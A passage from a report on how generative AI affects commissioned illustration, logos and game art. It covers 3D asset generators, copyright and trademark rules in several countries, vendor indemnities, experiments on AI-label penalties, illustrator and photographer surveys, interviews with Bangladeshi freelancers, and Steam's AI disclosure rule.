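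*AssetGen* (2026) describes a system that turns one picture into a simplified, textured 3D model in about 30 seconds on powerful hardware, with quality close to that of leading commercial tools. But the system doesn't ensure that the mesh is clean or deforms properly, and it adds no skeleton. A developer could use its output for static objects such as a barrel or a distant statue, but an animator would probably have to rebuild the mesh for a moving animal such as a running fox.

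Some researchers now generate the skeleton as well. *Rigel3D* (2026) trained a system on about 225,000 3D models with skeletons, so that it creates the body and skeleton together. In the paper's comparison, this worked better than adding a skeleton to a finished model. This is a step towards animated characters, but a skeleton in the right place doesn't guarantee that the surface around it bends well.

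An attractive picture of a 3D model hides all these faults, as it did with the bathroom in the Remote Labor Index. *Is This 3D Asset Usable?* (2026) therefore proposes showing buyers evidence from the file itself, such as the mesh structure, texture map and material resolution, though buyers would still have to know what a good mesh looks like.

### The five requirements by type of artwork

In the table, "largely met" means a client can usually get an acceptable result from the best tools of late 2026 within a few attempts. "Partly met" means the tools often succeed, but a skilled person still has to check or repair the work.

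| Requirement | Logos | Character art | Game assets | Simple diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact lettering and layout | Largely met, except for a set typeface or exact measurements | Rarely needed | Largely met for signs and icons | Largely met |
| Edits that leave the rest alone | Largely met for two or three small changes | Largely met for one picture, partly met over many rounds | Partly met | Largely met with code, partly met as a picture |
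| Character consistency | Needed only for mascots | Not needed for a single portrait, partly met for a series | Partly met | Not needed |
| Correct labels, links and quantities | Not needed | Not needed | Needed for maps and instructions, partly met | Largely met with code if the brief is right, partly met as a picture |
| Usable files | Partly met, since vector output exists but may need cleaning | Largely met where a pixel image is enough | Largely met for flat pictures, partly met for still 3D objects, not met for most animated models | Largely met with code |

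## Ownership rules and buyers' reactions

A generated picture can meet every requirement in the brief and still be a bad purchase, because the client may be unable to stop others from copying it or may face a claim that it copies someone else's work. The client's customers may also think less of the picture once they know it is AI-generated.

### Copyright in a picture made from prompts

Copyright lets the owner of a picture stop others from copying it. In the United States, it protects only what a human author has expressed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that prompting today's generators does not make someone an author, however detailed the prompts are. Prompts convey ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the program determines how those ideas are expressed.

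To illustrate the point, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The picture lacked the detailed wooden setting in the prompt. Gemini also supplied the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt later produced a very different cat.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office, revising a prompt hundreds of times does not make the resulting image copyrightable, because copyright protects original expression and not effort. Each new prompt produces another image that depends partly on chance, and picking the best one is more like buying a finished picture than drawing one.

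Like someone who prompts an image generator, a client who gives an illustrator detailed directions usually isn't the author of the result. But the client can buy the copyright from the illustrator. With a generator there is no copyright holder to buy it from, so part of a designer's fee pays for something the tool can't supply.

The courts have not changed this position so far. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case of Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named a machine as the author of a picture (Bomboy (2026), *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling against Thaler in place, but the justices could still take up human authorship in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026). Thaler's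 case has little bearing on an ordinary client, who would claim to be the author personally.

Jason Allen's case is a closer call. Allen won the Colorado prize in 2022 with a picture he refined through more than 600 prompts, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. He compares Midjourney to a camera. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture, Allen sued, and in January 2026 the Office asked the court to uphold its refusal. The case was still open in July (Romano Law, *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test*, 2026). If Allen wins, clients who revise their pictures at length may own the copyright in them.

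### How a client can get partial protection

Clients can already own part of an AI picture if a person contributes something visible. One artist fed a hand-drawn mask covered in roses into an image generator and got back a realistic version. The Copyright Office registered the work, but only for the human drawing still visible in it. It also registered a comic book with pictures from Midjourney, protecting the author's text and the arrangement of the pictures but not the pictures themselves.

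Editing an AI-generated image may also count as authorship. The Office says that tools for changing one region at a time can give a user control over individual elements, and it decides case by case whether the changes are creative enough. Arranging only two or three elements usually isn't creative enough. Clients who give a newer generator a rough sketch might therefore have a stronger copyright claim than those who only write a prompt, but if the sketch is a few mountain outlines, the copyright would cover little more than those outlines.

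Redrawing a generated logo as a vector file for $150 probably creates no new copyright, because a designer who copies the shapes faithfully adds skill but no new expression. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), a US appeals court refused protection for digital models that faithfully reproduced Toyota's cars. To create something the roaster could own, the designer would have to change the design itself.

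If a freelancer generates a picture with AI and signs over the copyright to a client who thinks a person made it, the contract may transfer nothing. The client might find out only when someone copies the picture and the client wants to sue. US copyright owners generally have to register a work before suing, and the application must disclose any substantial AI material.

### Logos need trademarks more than copyright

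A trademark is a sign that identifies the business a product comes from. The law protects it to prevent customer confusion, so it doesn't matter who or what drew it. The US Supreme Court said in 1879 that a trademark needs no originality or imagination and depends on being first to use it. The roaster can therefore register a generated mountain as a trademark if it is distinctive and doesn't conflict with an earlier mark.

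Trademark protection is narrower than copyright. The roaster could stop a rival from selling coffee under a confusingly similar mountain logo, but it probably couldn't stop a tyre company from using the logo or a student from printing it on a poster. Neither use would do a small coffee business much harm. Many logos would also get little copyright protection even if a person designed them, because US copyright law doesn't protect plain lettering or familiar shapes.

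The lack of copyright in an AI-generated logo is therefore a weak reason for a small firm to hire a designer. The risk that the logo will clash with an existing trademark is a stronger reason, as in the earlier logo example.

### Characters need copyright more

A character can earn money long after the artist delivers the picture, because toy makers and publishers pay for a licence to copy the character. If nobody owns the copyright, they can copy the picture without paying. A trademark helps where the character is used as a brand, for example on a label, but it doesn't give the owner control over every picture of the character.

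Suppose the game developer who needed twelve poses of a fox could generate them for $80 or hire an illustrator for $640. If the game becomes a hit, the fox could bring in $20,000 from toys and T-shirts, and without copyright the developer would lose half of that to copies. The expected loss from using AI is $10,000 multiplied by the chance of a hit. At a 3% chance the loss is $300, and AI is cheaper. At 10% it is $1,000, and hiring is cheaper. The two choices cost the same at about 5.6%.

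The developer could keep some of the rights more cheaply by paying an illustrator $150 to draw one reference fox and generating the other eleven poses from it. With an hour of briefing and $73 of the developer's time for the attempts, the total is about $263. Anyone who copied a generated pose would probably be copying the drawn fox too, and the developer could own that drawing. The illustrator would still have a commission, but at a quarter of the fee.

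Ownership rules don't matter to a role-playing gamer who wants a portrait of an elf and will never license it, or to most buyers of blog pictures and simple diagrams. They protect commissions mainly when the client expects to earn money from the picture itself, as with children's book characters, game heroes and mascots with their own merchandise.

### Rules outside the United States

Copyright law varies by country, so a client may own the copyright in a picture in one country but not in another. The table draws on the Copyright Office's survey and the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

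| Place | A picture made with prompts alone |
|---|---|
| United States | No copyright |
| European Union | Probably no copyright, since the law requires an author's own creative choices |
| South Korea | No registration unless a person contributed creatively to the picture |
| Japan | Depends on the instructions, the number of attempts, the choice among results and later changes by hand |
| China | Some courts have protected such pictures |
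| United Kingdom | Copyright for 50 years, usually owned by the person who wrote the prompt |

Under Japan's guidelines, repeated attempts and selection count toward authorship, but the US Copyright Office says neither makes someone an author. A Chinese court ruled for a user whose AI-generated picture someone else had shared online, because the user had determined some of its details through prompts.

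In Britain, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers works that a computer generates without a human author, and gives the rights to whoever made the arrangements needed to create them. Parliament had weather maps and early expert systems in mind, which were expensive to produce.

Section 9(3) may contradict itself. It applies only to original works, and the courts now define originality as an author's own intellectual creation, a test that a work with no human author seems bound to fail. The government thinks a court would be unlikely to say that the section can never apply. But no case has settled how it would apply, so a firm that relies on it for its mascot can't be sure the mascot is protected.

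In March 2026, the UK government proposed removing this protection while keeping copyright for work that people make with AI's help. *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, a summary by the law firm RPC, also describes removal as likely. Removal would bring Britain closer to the American position and give British clients another reason to pay a designer for a drawing.

### Who pays if the picture copies someone else

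A client can also face a claim from another rights holder, though the largest lawsuits so far target the companies that make the tools. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney for copyright infringement. In September 2026, a judge approved a procedure for giving the studios' lawyers access to the pictures and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of Midjourney's model (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026)). In April, another judge let most of Getty Images' American case against Stability AI go ahead, including copyright and trademark claims (Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026)). Getty says Stability copied more than 12 million photographs to train its models.

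Buyers of artwork can also be sued over the pictures they publish, whoever made them. A freelance artist sued the publisher Hachette, alleging that it had used AI to base covers for Sandra Brown's novels on the artist's work. In July 2026, a New York judge dismissed the claims for now because the artist had not shown that the covers were substantially similar (Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*). The ruling suggests that resemblance in general style won't be enough to win.

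In 2023, Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all promised to cover such claims, mainly for paying business customers. A customer who switches off the safety filters or knowingly copies someone else's work usually loses the cover. The promises from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have also excluded trademark claims that arise from using a picture commercially. That leaves the roaster without cover for the most likely problem with a generated logo, a clash with another firm's trademark.

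For illustrations, though, a large company's promise may protect the client better than a freelancer's. A designer who charges $400 can promise that the work is original but probably couldn't pay a $50,000 judgment. Clients who worry about lawsuits may therefore prefer a business AI subscription to a freelancer, while those who worry about ownership should prefer the freelancer.

### What happens when people see an AI label

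In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people AI-made paintings that were randomly labelled as the work of a human or of AI. In two studies of about 150 people each, participants rated the paintings labelled as human-made higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. Because the labels were random, differences between the paintings can't explain the higher ratings.

In six experiments with 2,965 people, described in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) found that people valued art less when they thought AI had made it. This held even if they said they couldn't tell it from human art or believed a person had worked with the AI. Seeing work labelled as AI also made people rate human work as more creative.

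These experiments establish that the penalty exists, but they measure reactions to art, where people care about the artist. Someone reading a menu or a flowchart may not think about who drew it. The participants also gave their ratings in a survey without spending any money, whereas buyers who reject a cheaper picture have to pay more for another one.

Real purchases suggest that many buyers will accept pictures labelled as AI-generated. The stock site that Goldberg and Lam studied required sellers to label AI pictures, and total sales still rose. Some buyers may have missed the labels, but the rise makes a widespread refusal to buy seem unlikely.

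### Adverts with and without disclosure

Advertising provides better evidence on commercial pictures, because companies can count clicks. *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (Lee, Todri and colleagues, 2025) compared adverts by human experts with adverts that AI had created or only modified. In field testing, the AI-created adverts got about 19% more clicks than the experts' adverts, while the AI-modified ones did no better. Telling people that AI was involved reduced an advert's effectiveness by nearly a third.

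If both figures apply to the same advert, an AI version would get about 1,190 clicks without disclosure and about 815 with it, for every 1,000 clicks on a human-made version. The AI version would still get more clicks than the human-made one if fewer than about half of the people who saw it knew its origin.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) showed 800 participants pairs of adverts, one made by people and one by AI, and asked which they preferred. The adverts used four methods of persuasion, such as appealing to authority or suggesting that supplies were limited. Participants chose the AI advert 59.1% of the time. They then guessed which advert was AI-generated. Among those who guessed correctly, preference for the AI advert was about 21 percentage points lower, though 29.4% still chose it.

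The 21 points may overstate the effect of knowing an advert's origin. Participants stated their preference first and guessed the origin later, so some may have decided that the advert they disliked must be the AI one. Assigning labels at random avoids this problem. The study also can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the wording, and chatbots may have written better slogans.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), about 2,300 people made adverts for a think tank, each working with either another person or an AI agent. Raters preferred the text from the human-AI teams but the pictures from the human pairs. The researchers then ran 2,000 of the adverts on X, where the adverts received about five million views. The two kinds of team did about equally well, and adverts with better pictures got more clicks.

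*Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) reports that 1,152 of the 2,000 adverts in the same field test came from human-AI teams. The researchers spread these evenly over ten levels of predicted clicks to include both weak and strong ones. They ran all 2,000 in 400 campaigns that didn't overlap geographically, with five adverts competing in each. This is a fairer test than picking each side's best work, but it measures what ordinary participants can do with AI rather than how AI compares with a professional illustrator. The study also came out in March 2025, before most of the improvements in image generators described earlier.

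Together, the results suggest that undisclosed AI adverts now do about as well as human-made ones, or better, and that much of the penalty depends on people knowing that AI was used. Similarly, Fable 5.2 came close to the human designers in blind votes on Contra's design briefs. A client who doesn't tell customers about AI therefore has little commercial reason to avoid it, unless someone finds out.

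Britain doesn't require AI labels, according to the UK Government, but several countries have introduced disclosure rules, and some game stores ask developers to disclose AI content. If labels become common and people notice them, the penalty for AI images would make human work more valuable in advertising. But people may stop paying attention to labels if every picture carries one.

### An app that paints for each user

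The design studio The Working Assembly used AI illustrations in the new brand identity it created for Untold, a voice-journalling app. A writer for the design magazine Creative Boom questioned the decision, and a designer who read the article asked why the studio hadn't commissioned an illustrator.

The studio's founder, Jolene Delisle, answered in Creative Boom's *I questioned TWA's use of AI illustration in a branding project* (2 September 2026). Untold's pictures respond to what each user says about their feelings and experiences, so a fixed library wouldn't have worked. A member of the studio's team made an original illustration, and the studio built an AI agent around it with rules for texture, light and composition. Delisle says the aim wasn't to save money and that the studio regularly commissions illustrators.

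The argument is plausible. If 10,000 people open the app in a day, no illustrator could paint a picture for each of them. Most of those pictures meet new demand that only a machine could satisfy, so they don't count as substitution.

The studio could have hired an outside illustrator for the original picture. Creative Boom's writer says the system is based on illustration commissioned from a human, but Delisle says someone on the team made the picture. An outside artist might also have painted a few dozen scenes for the app to choose from, and only the studio knows whether it would have paid for them without AI. A studio has good reason to tell a magazine for designers that it took no work from illustrators.

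Delisle expects designers to spend less time making each piece and more time setting rules, choosing and editing. For freelancers, that could mean one well-paid reference picture instead of a long series, much like the developer's fox.

The airline Cathay Pacific's May 2026 campaign used Artfair, a platform from the AI company Bria that generates pictures in the styles of artists who have signed up. Artists are paid each time someone uses their style, according to Ads of Brands' *Publicis London Debuts Ethical AI Art Platform Artfair by Bria* (2026). The announcement gives no amounts, so the payments can't be compared with a commission. The arrangement lets a brand use AI and still tell customers that artists were paid, which may soften the label penalty.

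### Does handmade work earn more?

Some illustration agents say that visibly handmade work has become more valuable because there are now so many smooth AI pictures. *The Market for Imperfection*, an essay based on interviews and trade reports from late 2025, describes a revival of woodblock prints, linocuts, hand lettering and rough brushwork. London's Central Illustration Agency signed a Japanese woodblock printmaker, and IllustrationX took on a linocut artist. Spotify used hand-drawn illustration in its 2025 Wrapped campaign.

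The essay says that visible brushstrokes command a premium but gives no prices. Agents also have an interest in promoting the artists they represent. An agency that signs one printmaker may have lost orders for ten digital illustrators. The essay itself says that making a living from illustration became harder in 2025, and it predicts that artists with competent but undistinctive styles will suffer most.

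The label experiments give the claim some support, since people valued human work more when they compared it with AI work, though they had to be told which was which. An image generator can imitate a linocut, including the uneven ink, so a rough texture doesn't show who made the picture. If handmade work does earn more, clients are probably paying for an identifiable artist and a story they can tell their customers, for example with a film of the printmaker at work.

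Most freelancers on Upwork or Fiverr are unlikely to earn that kind of premium. A brand may pay extra for a known printmaker, but a café that wants a $50 picture for its website will rarely pay to advertise who drew it. Agencies could test the claim by publishing their fees and the number of commissions for handmade and digital work over several years.

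## Surveys and interviews with illustrators and designers

Artists' associations regularly ask illustrators what work they have lost. The answers cover many commissions that never pass through a freelance platform, such as book covers and magazine illustrations. But illustrators who have lost the most work are also the most likely to reply, so the headline figures may overstate the losses.

### What British illustrators reported in 2026

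In 2026, 46% of the illustrators who answered a survey by the Association of Illustrators, a British professional body, said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI. The association's figure for 2025 was 32%. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that 549 illustrators took part in the 2026 survey and that comics artists were among those who lost work.

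Beijing News' *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), which draws on the trade magazine The Bookseller, gives more of the results. More than half of the respondents had earned less from illustration in the previous 12 months, and 22% had lost over half of that income. Clients had pressed 31% to accept lower fees and 27% to work to shorter deadlines. Clients had sent AI-generated pictures to 62% of the illustrators as part of a brief or mood board (a collection of images showing the look a client wants), and 36% had been asked to copy, alter or redraw an AI picture.

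The survey therefore contains all three forms of substitution, from lost jobs to lower fees.

Among respondents who knew they had lost income from work displaced by AI and could estimate the amount, just over half put their loss in the past year at £2,500 or more, 40% at £5,000 or more and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. The median was therefore between £2,500 and £5,000. For 2025, the association published an average loss instead, which 1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* gives as £9,262. A few very large losses can pull an average far above the median, so the lower median doesn't show that losses have shrunk.

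Researchers at CREATe, a British copyright research centre, found that the median UK visual artist earns £12,500 a year. The average reported loss of £9,262 is about three quarters of that. Either the illustrators who reported losses earned much more than the median, or a few very high estimates raised the average.

Illustrators who described themselves as belonging to a marginalized group were more likely to have lost work (60%) than other illustrators (36%). For these rates to average 46%, the first group must have made up about 42% of respondents. If its true share of British illustrators is 20%, the same rates would give an overall figure of about 41%, so a survey's result can shift by several points depending on who answers.

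### How the association asked

The Association of Illustrators invited replies through an open call, *AI and the Future of Illustration*. The call begins by naming harms that some illustrators already see, including lower fees, shorter deadlines and imitation of their style. In it, the association also explains that it will use the data in campaigns and in talks with the British government.

Illustrators who have just lost a client to AI may be more willing to spend ten minutes on such a survey than those whose work is steady, a bias called self-selection. The Association of Illustrators asked for replies from people whom AI had affected "not at all", which should have reduced this bias a little. The opening list may also influence the answers, because someone who has just read that AI is reducing fees may be quicker to blame AI for a low offer. Most questions were optional, so each percentage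 may be based on a different number of people.

A random sample of 549 would put the true figure within about four points of 46%. That margin does not apply here because it accounts only for chance in sampling, not for people's reasons for replying.

The rise from 32% to 46% is more believable than either figure alone if similar people answered both surveys. According to SmarterArticles' blog post *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (2026), the association collected the 2025 replies for a government consultation on AI and copyright, so both surveys had a political purpose. But the 2026 report also uses a 2025 survey of 5,000 people, and the two groups of respondents may have differed.

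The question seems to cover any job lost to AI so far, not just those lost in the past year, so the share reporting a loss cannot fall as long as the same people answer. If they did, about one in five of the illustrators who had lost no jobs to AI by 2025 lost one in the following year.

An older survey fits the same upward trend. In January 2024, 26% of the illustrators who replied to the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, said they had already lost work to AI (Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators*). The union has 12,500 members and received nearly 800 replies in total from writers, translators and illustrators, so at most about one in sixteen members answered.

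### Photographers and the missing 80%

The Association of Photographers, another British body, asked its members similar questions in January 2025 and January 2026. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that 58% of respondents in each survey had lost commissioned work to generative AI, and that the average loss rose from £14,400 to £34,900.

About 3,000 members could have answered this survey. About 600 replied, and about 350 of those reported lost work. Nobody knows how many of the other 2,400 lost work, so the share of all members who did could be anywhere from about 12% to about 92%.

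| Share of the silent members who lost work | Share of all members who lost work |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| 29% (half the rate of those who replied) | 35% |
| 58% (the same rate) | 58% |
| All | 92% |

The second row seems the most plausible, since photographers who lost work had more reason to reply, but the survey can't confirm it. Even at the lowest figure, about 350 professional photographers believe they have lost a commission to AI.

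The association's total is much less reliable. PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* reports a loss of £104.7 million across the membership, which is exactly the average loss of £34,900 multiplied by all 3,000 members, including the 2,400 who did not reply. The respondents' own losses come to about £21 million if £34,900 is the average for everyone who replied, or about £12 million if it is the average only for those who lost work.

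Other answers are hard to reconcile. In PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*, respondents reported that their incomes had risen by 10% in a year, while the number of commissioned images they licensed had fallen by 65%. If all their income came from those images, each image would now have to earn about three times as much. More likely, photographers earned more from other work, or the two figures cover different people. A photographer can also lose a £5,000 job to AI in a year when their income rises, because the loss is relative to what they would otherwise have earned.

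Both associations used their results in a joint report, *Brave New World?*, published in January 2026 with bodies for authors, musicians and performers. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* reports that the evidence came from more than 10,000 creators. The five organisations support over 80,000 people, according to Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*, so roughly one in eight may have contributed. The organisations published the report to win stronger copyright rules, so the associations had no incentive to find and count members who are doing well, though this doesn't make the answers false.

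### Verified artists and software customers

Another problem with open surveys is that anyone can claim to be an illustrator. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) recruited 35 artists at a professional convention or through artists they trusted, and 343 online, mostly through social media. They required the online group to provide evidence of professional work, such as a portfolio, before sending them a personal link to the survey. The 378 participants responded between October 2025 and January 2026 and were not paid.

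Of these artists, 80% believed they compete with generative AI, but fewer reported that it had already harmed them. 61% said AI had disrupted their employment or business, and 54% said it had reduced their income, while 43% reported no change in income.

Checking portfolios helps exclude impostors, but it doesn't make the sample representative. Among participants, 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it in their work. Jiang and colleagues warn that people with strong negative views were probably more likely to take part, because the invitation described a study of AI's impact on the workplace. The first author, also a professional illustrator, recruited through personal contacts, and most participants lived in the United States.

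Companies that sell creative tools get very different answers. In *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, May (2026) reports that Envato, which sells design templates and AI tools, surveyed 1,033 creatives and found that 58% use AI every day. Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) places the largest group of participants, 41%, in a "pragmatic middle", and 86% of that group said AI had been positive for their work.

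It can't be true of the same profession that 85% never use AI and 58% use it daily. Part of the gap exists because "creatives" is a broader category than visual artists, but recruitment probably explains much of the rest. Artists who refuse AI share surveys critical of it with their friends, while a software company can most easily reach people who buy software.

The two sides agree more about money. Only one in four of Envato's respondents reported any financial gain from AI, so even most frequent users reported none. Over half of them also don't tell clients that they use it, so some clients may be unknowingly buying images that no one holds the copyright to.

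Answers to specific questions are also more consistent across surveys than answers to general ones. Among the verified artists, 33% said clients or employers now expected faster work, close to the 27% of British illustrators who reported pressure to shorten deadlines. These answers are more consistent because people can report a shorter deadline without deciding what caused their income to fall.

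In Japan, only about 12% of creative workers reported losing income to AI in the past year. Asking about income lost in the past year is narrower than asking whether an illustrator has ever lost a job, and the sample covered a wider range of occupations, so the Japanese and British figures can both be right.

### Which clients refuse AI

In the study of verified artists, roughly a third said that clients or superiors encouraged AI, a third that they discouraged it, and a third neither. Some in the last group had clients on both sides. One illustrator said that publishing clients strictly enforce bans on AI, while advertising clients are more open to it. A scientific illustrator said that being caught with AI art is "a death sentence" for an illustrator, because art directors would blacklist them.

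Clients who discouraged AI mostly worried about copyright, quality and their reputation. Copyright ownership matters more to a publisher, which sells the picture as part of a book, than to an advertiser, which may replace it after two weeks.

Private customers were often just as opposed to AI. Artists who sell at conventions or take personal commissions told Jiang and colleagues that their customers value human work and that many conventions ban AI pictures from the sales area. One illustrator and printer had gained customers because of AI. In a survey of 1,500 illustrators that did not focus on AI, children's publishing and private commissions were still strong (The Daily Cartoonist, *State of Illustration 2025*, 2025).

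This fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that one-off character portraits will be among the first commissions displaced. One reason may be that some of these customers want a picture by a particular artist, which a generator can't provide. The surveys don't cover customers who used to buy portraits and now generate them, since an artist at a convention stall meets only those who still come. Some artists also choose clients who reject AI, which makes such clients look more common than they are.

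Artists who reported being encouraged to use AI tended to be employees. *Hired to draw, told to prompt* (Azmi, 2026) describes Ain Moses, a 25-year-old in Malaysia who joined a textbook publisher as an illustrator after finishing a graphic design degree in 2025. She found that the job consisted of typing instructions into an image generator, and she calls the role "prompt editor".

The publisher still employed an illustrator, so payroll statistics would show no loss. Data from freelance platforms would not show one either, even if the publisher had previously commissioned some of those pictures. Moses described the experience in an Instagram post that received about seven million views. She then resigned and won a children's book commission and character design work for a theme park, according to SmarterArticles. Few illustrators who leave such a job can expect that much publicity.

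### Two-dollar logos in Bangladesh

Freelancers in low-income countries do many of the cheapest design jobs on international platforms, but Western associations don't survey them. Between May and August 2025, Naim Bin Hasan, a researcher who had freelanced for three years, interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh. Eleven worked in design and media, and 25 of the 30 were students.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) reports that 21 participants used generative AI in their work and 16 said it was replacing freelance work, with 13 in both groups. Of the 11 participants in design and media, 10 used it and 7 saw it replacing work. Several participants thought simple logos and banners were most at risk and expected people to keep the harder tasks.

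One participant, Sajjad Hossain (a pseudonym), said his circle had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people were now charging one to three dollars. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then template sites such as Canva, and then AI. This is one person's account, and cheap AI tools may also explain why so many newcomers could offer logos.

Another participant, Israt Jahan, had clients who made low offers and, when she asked why, told her they could do the job with AI too. Even if the client has never tried this, a designer who believes the threat, or fears that a competitor will accept the lower fee, has to accept the offer. Exposure scores and precision tests can't measure this kind of loss because it depends on what the client thinks AI can do.

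Hasan calls the freelancers' position an "adoption bind". Each adopts AI to stay ahead of the freelancers it replaces, but when competitors and clients have the same tools, the price of the work falls for everyone. For example, a freelancer who used to spend two hours on a $5 logo might now spend 15 minutes on a $2 one. Pay per hour rises from $2.50 to $8, but the freelancer now needs 50 orders a month to earn the $100 that 20 logos used to bring in. With 30 orders, the income drops to $60.

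The interviews support each half of this argument but not the link between them. Participants worked faster, and some saw prices fall, but none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Only three of the 30 described pressure on prices directly. Hasan recruited participants through personal networks and Facebook groups and categorized their answers without a second researcher. He presents the bind as an idea to test.

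### From drawing to correcting

Some Bangladeshi clients now use AI to generate an idea before hiring a freelancer. Lamia Siddiqua, a graphic designer, told Hasan that many clients send her the AI-generated idea as the brief and that she then has to redo it. Clients had asked 36% of British illustrators to copy or rework AI pictures, which suggests that this practice is no longer rare.

Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that repairing AI output erodes freelancers' skills. Freelancers learn mostly through paid jobs, so someone who spends the week on repairs gets less practice at making originals. Clients also see repairs as easy and pay less for them, even though finding a subtle mistake can take more skill than doing the job from scratch. When AI improves, it takes over the repairs as well, leaving the freelancer without the old skill or a new one.

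The paper argues a position and draws on interviews that are still under way. Its two detailed cases are translation, where checking machine drafts became a standard and cheaper service, and software. The argument may apply less to design. A designer who redraws a generated mountain as clean vector shapes still practises drawing, and one who directs a set of 200 icons practises judgement, though retouching extra fingers all day teaches much less. The best support from creative work is Queen Mary University of London's *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI*, which describes British workers reviewing AI output instead of making their own, and the value of creative work falling as a result.

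If Rajpal is right, today's clean-up jobs are a poor substitute for the commissions they replace, even where the number of contracts holds steady. The British survey currently counts requests for redraws, but it could test part of this argument by also asking what clients pay for a redraw and how long it takes.

### Why the client didn't call

Illustrators can be sure they have lost a job to AI when the client says so or when a generated picture replaces their work. Often, however, the client gives no explanation. The cartoonist Lana Grushnik told Creative Boom that she had no jobs in 2025, although people kept praising her work before they stopped replying. They may have used a generator, hired a cheaper illustrator or cancelled the project, and she had no way to find out.

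Illustrators also attribute lost work and income to causes other than AI. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, the watercolour illustrator Willa Gebbie mentions smaller budgets, agencies that have lost contracts and magazines that have closed. Another illustrator is now offered £350 for some covers, compared with about £450 fifteen years ago. Some say they are busier than ever. According to CREATe, the median earnings of British visual artists have fallen by almost half in real terms since 2010, but image generators arrived only in 2022. In its report, the Association of Illustrators also warns against blaming AI alone, and points to the weak economy and years of tight creative budgets.

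Surveys of designers can also undercount lost work, because they can't count jobs that clients never posted. Suppose 50 out of every 100 illustrators have lost a job to AI, and 20 of the 50 never find out. If 16 of the other 50 wrongly blame AI for a client's silence, 46 will report losing work to AI, which is close to the true figure only because the mistakes nearly cancel. The association's estimates of money lost avoid part of this problem, since they come only from people who knew they had lost work to AI. The answers about AI pictures in briefs avoid most of it, because the illustrator has the picture.

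### Changes that job records miss

A platform's records would show Siddiqua's redrawing job as an ordinary design contract, and only the final price of Jahan's job, not the client's remark about AI. They would not show that Hossain had moved from graphic design to academic writing because the basic design jobs had gone. A study that follows freelancers across all their work might find his earnings unchanged and miss that he had left design.

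Records also omit people who never start. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues about younger artists who were giving up because they saw no future in art. Hasan similarly says that beginners learn by designing simple logos, and that this work is disappearing. The effect on the supply of experienced designers would take years to appear in contract data.

Interviews can show how clients use AI in negotiations but not how often. For that, Hasan suggests using platform data to track the price of the same kind of task over time and the share of jobs that go to new accounts. Platforms could also ask clients who close a design post without hiring anyone whether they used AI instead, since usually only the client knows.

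## Game studios and commissioned game art

Since January 2024, Steam, the largest online store for PC games, has required developers to disclose on a game's store page if they used generative AI. These disclosures are a partial public record of what clients did instead of hiring illustrators, which surveys of illustrators can't show. The developers range from people working alone in the evenings to studios with hundreds of staff, so the disclosures also help to show how a client's budget and audience affect the choice between AI and commissioned art.

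### What the rule covers

Valve, which runs Steam, makes every developer fill in a questionnaire before a game goes on sale. According to Valve's *Content Survey*, developers have to describe any content they made with AI during development and any that AI generates while someone plays. Valve's staff compare the answers with the game and its store page.

In January 2026, Valve rewrote Steam's generative AI disclosure form to focus on what players see and hear. This covers the store page and marketing material as well as the art, music and writing in the game, according to PCGamesN's *Steam's new gen-AI declaration form focuses on what you actually see*. VGC's *Valve has 'significantly' rewritten Steam's rules* reports that developers don't have to disclose AI tools that only make their work more efficient, such as code helpers.

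The rule therefore doesn't cover most concept sketches. A studio that generates 200 sketches of a castle and has an employee draw the final version probably has nothing to disclose, even if it used to pay a freelancer for the sketches.

The label also doesn't show how much AI a developer used. Typical NPC, a visual novel made entirely of AI-generated images (PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review*), gets the same label as a game with one generated painting. Some developers fail to disclose AI content, as 11 Bit Studios did in 2025 with AI-generated text in The Alters (WN Hub's *A study reveals that 7% of the entire game catalog on Steam*). Others may not know that a freelancer used AI, since more than half of the creatives in Envato's survey don't tell their clients when they use it.

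### Two in five new games

The share of new games with the label has more than tripled since 2024. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* gives the counts from SteamDB, an independent database. The last column is the difference between the previous two columns.

| Year | New games | With an AI label | Share | Without a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12% | 16,194 |
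| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22% | 16,493 |
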